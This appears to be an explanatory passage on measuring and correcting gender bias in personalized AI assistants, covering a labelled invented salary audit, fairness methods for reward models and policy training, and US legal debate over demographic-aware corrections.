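An outsider can usually turn off only the memory as a whole. That removes the history from the policy's prompt and may remove it from the reward model too, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A developer can run the assistant in three ways:

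| Run | Policy reads the history | Reward model uses the history |
|---|---|---|
| Off | no | no |
| Policy only | yes | no |
| Full | yes | yes |

If the reward model selects among drafts, its share of the gap is the gap in the full run minus the gap in the policy-only run. This share depends on what the policy writes. If every draft for Robin contains the lower figure, the reward model can't choose the higher one, and its share will be zero even if its scores are unequal.

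If the developer used the personalized reward model to train the policy, switching it off afterwards doesn't undo the training. To measure the reward model's effect, the developer would have to train a second policy in the same way, but with a reward model that isn't conditioned on the user, and compare the two. Born and colleagues couldn't determine whether the gaps they measured came from the original training text, later training on human feedback, system prompts or the way models sample their answers. They suggest comparing versions of a model from different stages of training.

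### A worked report on the salary example

Suppose an auditor tests Robin's career assistant with the developer's cooperation. All the figures for the assistant are invented. The auditor writes a woman's and a man's version of 500 salary questions, collects ten answers to each version, and does this for each of four cues. When the cue is earlier chats, the woman's version comes with a real woman's chat history and the man's version with a real man's. The two people have the same occupation and have made similar requests for cautious or ambitious advice. The average recommendation is $80,000, and the auditor decides beforehand that a gap of $400 between the versions would matter.

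The gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of $3,900. The standard error is $3,900 / √500, or about $174, so each 95% interval extends about $340 either side of the estimate:

| Cue | Men's average minus women's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier chats | $900 | $560 to $1,240 |
| Style of writing | $650 | $310 to $990 |
| First name | $120 | −$220 to $460 |
| Explicit statement | −$300 | −$640 to $40 |

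The gap with earlier chats is clearly above the threshold, and it stays there if the auditor widens the intervals to allow for testing four cues. Writing style also produces a gap, but it could be smaller than $400. The results for names and explicit statements are inconclusive because both intervals include zero and gaps larger than $400. An auditor who had tested only explicit statements might have suspected a bias against men.

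With personalization off, the prompts for the earlier-chats test are identical, so the gap should be close to zero, and it is. When the policy reads the history but a generic reward model picks the draft, the gap is $350. The personalized reward model adds another $550, with an interval of $290 to $810.

The questions include the job, location, qualifications and experience, and salary records show the same range of offers for both versions. The auditor doesn't count sex as a valid reason for a lower figure, so the evidence supports no gap and the whole $900 is excess.

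When the assistant can read users' earlier chats, it recommends lower salaries to women than to comparable men. Nothing in the task warrants this gap, and the personalized reward model causes more than half of it. The report shouldn't claim that the assistant infers users' sex, because the topics of their chats could produce the same result.

The gap is about 1.1% of the average recommendation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) audited salary figures for matched résumés and found gender gaps of 0.98% to 2.82%. It compares them with the 5% gap at which EU law can require employers to review their pay, but that threshold applies to actual pay, not to a model's recommendations.

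The auditor would withdraw the verdict if closer matching on what users had asked for brought the gap below $400, since the assistant would then mostly be following requests. The auditor would also withdraw it if a repeat of the test with new histories found no gap. If the gap disappeared only after matching on unrelated topics, such as travel, the verdict would stand, but the explanation would now be that the assistant was lowering women's figures because of what they talk about. Any update to the policy, the reward model or the memory system would require a new test.

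## Corrections, and their effect on each group

In the worked audit, the personalized reward model widened the salary gap between men and women by $550. The developer could undo that by giving the reward model no information about users. But its scores would then mostly reflect common tastes, so they would be less accurate for people with rare tastes.

### What people with rare tastes lose

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with simulated users on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users ranks answers by a personal mixture of ten existing reward models. The researchers calculated how often other users would agree with each user's choices, and treated the 15 users with the least agreement as the minority. In DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five writing styles. The academic style has 60% of the users and the business style has 25%. The other three styles,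 including a literary one, have 5% each, and their users count as minorities.

The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer the user preferred:

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
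| Group preference optimization | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Extra weight on minority users | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

P-RLHF learns an embedding for each user. Without personalization, accuracy on Personal-LLM is almost 14 points lower for the minority and 1.4 points lower for the majority. On DSP, the minority's accuracy drops 38 points to 31%, while the majority's doesn't drop. The minority's result is worse than guessing because a model trained mostly on the majority's choices ranks the majority's favorite styles first.

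Personalization doesn't always help, however. Variational preference learning did no better than chance for the Personal-LLM minority, and group preference optimization did much worse. Zhao and colleagues blame the training objective, which sums the loss over all comparisons and so favors the most common tastes.

Their own method, PAFO, trains several models and then combines them. The developer first trains a personalized reward model on everyone, which serves the majority well. For each minority, the developer then trains a copy further on that minority's data alone. Finally, a single model learns from all these specialists. For each comparison, let m be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The final model minimizes

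loss = α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × cross-entropy between σ(m of the specialist) and σ(m of the final model)

If the specialist model for the user's group scores the chosen answer 1.5 points above the other answer, the final model learns to predict an 82% probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The developer needs group labels only during training.

In one example, a user with literary tastes preferred a rhyming answer about job hunting to a plain numbered list. P-RLHF scored the rhyme 3.77 points below the list, and PAFO scored it 0.66 points above.

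The combination is a compromise, since a minority specialist used alone on Personal-LLM was right 86.67% of the time for the minority but only 74.47% for the majority. PAFO's advantage over simpler methods is uncertain, because its lead over extra weighting for the Personal-LLM minority comes from five of only 300 test choices. On DSP, the clearer benefit is that PAFO didn't reduce the majority's accuracy, whereas extra weighting did.

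In PAFO, minorities are users with rare tastes, whatever their race or sex, so a Black user with common tastes belongs to the majority. The method can therefore help a protected group only to the extent that its members' tastes are rare. It also improves accuracy, but accurate predictions can still lead to unequal advice. In the invented population described earlier, a model that predicted everyone's choice perfectly would still give the high salary figure to 38% of women and 62% of men.

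### Constraints on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, use protected groups directly. Their method, FARO, calculates an average for each group i:

q_i = average of σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)) over group i's comparisons

This is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people actually chose. The developer then picks one of three constraints:

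- Demographic parity requires q_i to be nearly equal for all groups.
- Equalized odds requires the same, separately for comparisons the model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly.
- Counterfactual fairness requires the same among people who share a trait that may affect the answer, such as age in an educational chatbot.

The third name is misleading because the constraint compares different people of the same age, whereas a counterfactual pair changes one person's group and nothing else.

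During training, the program adds a penalty for each violation to the ordinary loss and raises that penalty while the violation continues. It compares every group with one reference group to keep the number of constraints manageable. If two groups are each within 0.02 of the reference, they are within 0.04 of each other.

All three constraints equalize how well the model predicts people's choices, but a model can satisfy them and still give women worse advice. For example, a model could predict a 38% chance of the high figure for every woman in the invented population and 62% for every man. Its average probability for the chosen answer would be 0.38² + 0.62², or about 0.53, for both sexes. It would satisfy all three constraints, but best-of-two selection would give every woman the lower figure.

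Choi and colleagues prove that the trained reward model meets its constraint up to a small slack. Part of the slack depends on the size of the smallest group, and halving that part takes four times as much data from that group.

For the policy, the guarantee is only relative:

violation of the policy trained with FARO ≤ violation of the policy trained without it + slack

If ordinary training produces a very unequal policy, FARO's policy could be just as unequal and still satisfy the guarantee. The proof assumes that a reward model with a smaller violation can't produce a policy with a larger one. This may not hold, because the constraint covers only the answers in the preference data, and a policy can generate other answers.

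A second result limits how much any training can worsen a policy:

violation after training ≤ violation before training + √(2 × KL)

KL divergence measures how far training moved the policy. Once it reaches 0.5, the added term is 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

The experiments used PRISM's preference data and three small language models. The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people in short scenarios. In the ambiguous ones, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table shows how far the models' answers to those questions leaned towards stereotypes, with zero meaning no leaning:

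| Model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy never fell by more than two points. But the baseline is the original language model, not a reward model trained on the same data without constraints, so ordinary training on PRISM may account for some of the improvement. Also, BBQ's questions are about people other than the user, so they don't test whether a model treats its users equally.

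The developer can apply the constraints to a reward model that never receives the user's group, or to one that does. In a third version, a language model infers the group from the prompt and passes the result to the reward model. For Robin, that version would introduce the inference that the correction is meant to make harmless.

### Four ways to train the policy

Demir and colleagues correct the policy's training and leave the reward model unchanged. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in a word for race or sex and should get equivalent answers. Each of the four objectives they propose compares the two sets of answers, which ordinary training never does.

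Response Matching compares the words. At each position t in an answer, it measures the difference between the policy's probabilities for the next token under the two prompts, q_t and q_t′:

loss = ordinary GRPO loss + λ × average Jensen-Shannon divergence between q_t and q_t′

The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

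The next method, Reward Symmetrization, scores each answer y under both prompts:

r_pair = ½ × [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Here τ is a simple program that swaps demographic words. It turns "He should call his doctor" into "She should call her doctor", and leaves phrases such as "White House" alone. It doesn't change names, and it can wrongly swap words that refer to someone else.

A weakness of averaging is that it can favor an answer that scores well under only one prompt. For example, an answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

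Reward Expectation Matching penalizes the difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers:

loss = ½ × (μ − μ′)²

μ is the average score of the answers to x under x, and μ′ is the average score of the answers to x′ under x′. In practice, the program reduces the reward of the best answers to whichever prompt has the higher average, and increases the reward of the best answers to the other. The ordinary reward still favors good answers, but the added term can be satisfied by making one group's answers worse.

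This method also relies on comparing scores across prompts, which have no common scale. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves that problem by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt:

loss = ½ × [avg r(x, y) − avg r(x, τ(y′))]² + ½ × [avg r(x′, y′) − avg r(x′, τ(y))]²

Suppose x asks about a female patient and x′ about a male one. The program rewrites the answers written for the man to refer to a woman, then scores them under x alongside the answers originally written for the woman. Any constant that the reward model adds for female patients raises both averages equally, so it cancels out. The program then does the reverse under x′.

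The salary example shows why this matters. In the earlier audit, the high and lower figures scored 2.3 and 2.0 with Alex's vector, and 1.4 and 1.6 with Robin's. The drafts contain no gendered words, so they need no rewriting:

| Figure for Alex | Figure for Robin | Difference without rescoring | Differences with Alex's and Robin's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | lower | 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| high | high | 0.9 | 0 and 0 |
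| lower | lower | 0.4 | 0 and 0 |

Without rescoring, the penalty is largest when both users get the higher figure, smaller when they get different figures, and smallest when both get the lower one. Training could therefore lower Alex's figure without raising Robin's. With rescoring, the penalty disappears whenever both users get the same advice, so the developer would still have to decide which figure to give them.

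Demir and colleagues tested their method on prompts that state the group, not on user vectors. To use it on a personalized reward model, a developer would need pairs of users who differ in group but have asked for the same kind of advice. Otherwise the training would also remove differences that users had requested.

### What the training achieved

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy more helpful but widened the differences between groups, including on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals. The ordinary version was also the least accurate of the five on questions where two groups should be treated alike. Three AI judges gave it the lowest scores for keeping advice, tone and assumed ability consistent, and for avoiding irrelevant remarks about identity.

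All four corrected versions scored about as well as the ordinary one on prompts that mentioned no people, so the corrections cost little general quality. Their effects on written answers differed:

- Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly in free text. Asked how to save money, it told a Black user about Black-led institutions and churches. It told a white user that race has no bearing on saving.
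- Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added long remarks about identity. A man who asked about mortgages got a neutral comparison, while a woman read that women often prefer fixed rates and that these were safer for her.
- Reward Expectation Matching still changed the substance of some answers and added remarks about diversity for one group only.
- Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the highest scores from the judges. Its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary remarks and disclaimers.

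The mortgage answer has the same problem as Robin's salary figure, because it gives one woman advice based on what women in general supposedly prefer.

No correction returned the policy to its starting point, where answers written for either group scored nearly the same. After training with the best method, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than rewritten answers for the other group. Between two single answers, a lead of that size corresponds to a predicted preference of 60% to 73% for the higher-scoring one. A stronger correction narrowed the gap on DiscrimEval further but lowered the judges' scores and the general quality of the answers.

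The three judge models agreed only modestly after correcting for chance, so their scores are noisy. The scores still showed problems that BBQ missed. The ordinary version looked less biased on BBQ than the model it started from, but its written answers got worse on all four of the judges' measures. FARO's improvements on BBQ are therefore weak evidence about the answers users read.

Demir and colleagues also tested whether a corrected policy still adapts its answers when the group matters, for instance when someone asks for notable female filmmakers. They added 379 such pairs to the training data and applied the correction only to pairs that should get equivalent answers. The judges' scores for group-specific answers fell under ordinary training but stayed near their starting level with either correction. The corrected models used relevant information about the group as much as the ordinarily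 trained model did.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching was less accurate than ordinary training on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment. In this mixed training, the gap on DiscrimEval also grew as much with the corrections as without them. The policy had partly learned when to adapt, but lost some of the equality that the correction was meant to provide.

### Blocking, editing and asking

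Each of these training runs took about 30 hours on three large graphics processors. A developer can first try changing what the assistant stores or how it asks for information, which takes less computation.

The assistant could refuse to store sensitive inferences, such as "the user is a woman". This would remove explicit labels from a memory or a written persona, but it would not help Robin in the invented population, because that model never stored anyone's sex and learned its pattern from choices between warm and blunt answers.

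Restricting the model by subject would work better. If it used only past salary choices for salary questions, it would initially predict a 50% preference for the high figure for both Alex and Robin, instead of 61% and 39%. After each had chosen the high figure once, it would predict 68% for both, instead of 74% and 59%. However, it would have no basis for personalizing predictions for users who had never compared salary advice.

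Blocking can also remove information that a task needs. An assistant that never records that a user is pregnant can't warn that user about a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy. Whether to block a trait should therefore depend on the question as well as the trait.

Letting users see and edit their profiles is practical when the profiles are written personas. Robin could delete "values modest, reassuring advice", but nobody can usefully edit a vector of 300 numbers. Even with a persona, Robin would have to know that this harmless-looking phrase lowers salary figures. The people whose profiles are most wrong may also be the least likely to check them, since a man whom the assistant takes for a woman has no reason to suspect it. An edit should change every copy of the information. Deleting a line from the persona achieves little if the reward model still uses a vector calculated from the same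 chats, and it can't undo what the policy has already learned in training.

The most direct correction is to ask Robin whether a cautious or an ambitious figure would be better, which doesn't require asking about Robin's sex. The assistant should then follow the answer, because a model that treats it as one more past choice would still predict different preferences for Alex and Robin.

In the invented population, the measures have these effects:

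| Measure | Women who get the high figure | Men who get the high figure | Users who get the figure they would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each sex's average | 0% | 100% | 62% |
| Use no information about users | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Use one past salary choice | 38% | 62% | 68% |
| Ask which figure the user wants | 38% | 62% | 100% |
| Show both figures and explain the risk | 100% | 100% | 100% |

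Using no information makes the groups equal but gives half the users a figure they wouldn't choose. Asking serves individuals much better but leaves a gap of 24 percentage points between women and men. Showing both figures avoids having to choose between group equality and individual preference, but it is possible only when the answer can include every option. An assistant that selects ten job vacancies from thousands can't include them all, so it still has to choose between the two aims.

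### Whether the correction is itself discrimination

FARO requires data on which group each person belongs to, and so does checking whether any correction worked. US law restricts decisions based on race or sex, even well-meant ones, so a developer who uses these attributes to equalize results could face a claim of disparate treatment.

The question became more pressing after *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to the opinion, as published by FindLaw, North Carolina's application readers had to consider each applicant's race and could give a substantial "plus" for it. The Court objected that such programs lacked measurable goals and an end point, relied on stereotypes and used race against some applicants. It added, in a passage that Fagan quotes, that what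 "cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

The US Justice Department (2026) took the strict side when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's first AI Act, arguing that the state violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparate impact. According to PPC Land (2026), the department reasoned that to remove a disparity, a developer has to measure results by group and adjust the algorithm in favor of the group that is behind. In hiring or admissions, whatever one group gains another loses, so the department considers the adjustment itself discrimination.

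In the complaint's own example, white applicants are the disadvantaged group, because an algorithm happens to favor applicants from mostly minority postcodes. In a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department objects to any "demographic-conscious use of AI". According to Rocky Mountain Voice, it also argues that a remedy for past discrimination needs evidence of specific discriminatory acts, and that no such evidence exists for AI developers.

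Colorado replaced the Act before the court decided whether this was right. The court had suspended enforcement on April 27, 2026 until it could rule on xAI's request for an injunction, according to the law firm Proskauer. EPIC thought the change might make some or all of the claims moot.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that scholars should ask whether using race to correct an algorithm is discrimination before asking whether it is justified. Many assume that every such use is discrimination and needs a special justification. But companies lawfully collect data on race, and courts have allowed employers to seek a more diverse pool of applicants. Replacing unrepresentative training data or redefining what a model predicts removes an unfair obstacle without preferring one person to another.

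Her main argument is that nobody has a right to the model that favors them, because developers make many choices and several models can be equally accurate overall while disagreeing about individuals. A claim of reverse discrimination, she says, wrongly assumes that there was a correct model before the correction and that someone was entitled to its results. Fagan proposes a compatible rule that developers should remove proxies whenever the model is just as accurate without them.

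Kim's article came out before the Harvard ruling, which makes courts more suspicious of any use of race. But the two universities used race to judge individual applicants, and the ruling doesn't address whether a developer may use it to test or train a model. An earlier case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), supports both sides. The Supreme Court held that a city violated Title VII when it threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

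That distinction favors corrections made in training over adjustments to individual scores. Training a policy to give the same answer to prompts that differ only in sex is the easiest correction to defend, because it aims to make sex irrelevant to the result. It would also pass the but-for test in *Bostock*. FARO is harder to defend because its constraints use people's actual groups, though its simplest version never uses a person's group to score an answer. Sharma's feature adjuster doesn't either, but Sharma considers its legality unsettled.

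Kim regards models that use race when making predictions as a gray area. A developer could, for example, add half a point to the high figure's lead whenever the system takes the user for a woman. For Robin, that lead would rise from −0.2 to +0.3, the same as for Alex. But a man with Robin's history, correctly identified as a man, would still get the lower figure because of his sex. In an employer's tool, this would resemble adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, which Title VII has expressly banned since 1991.
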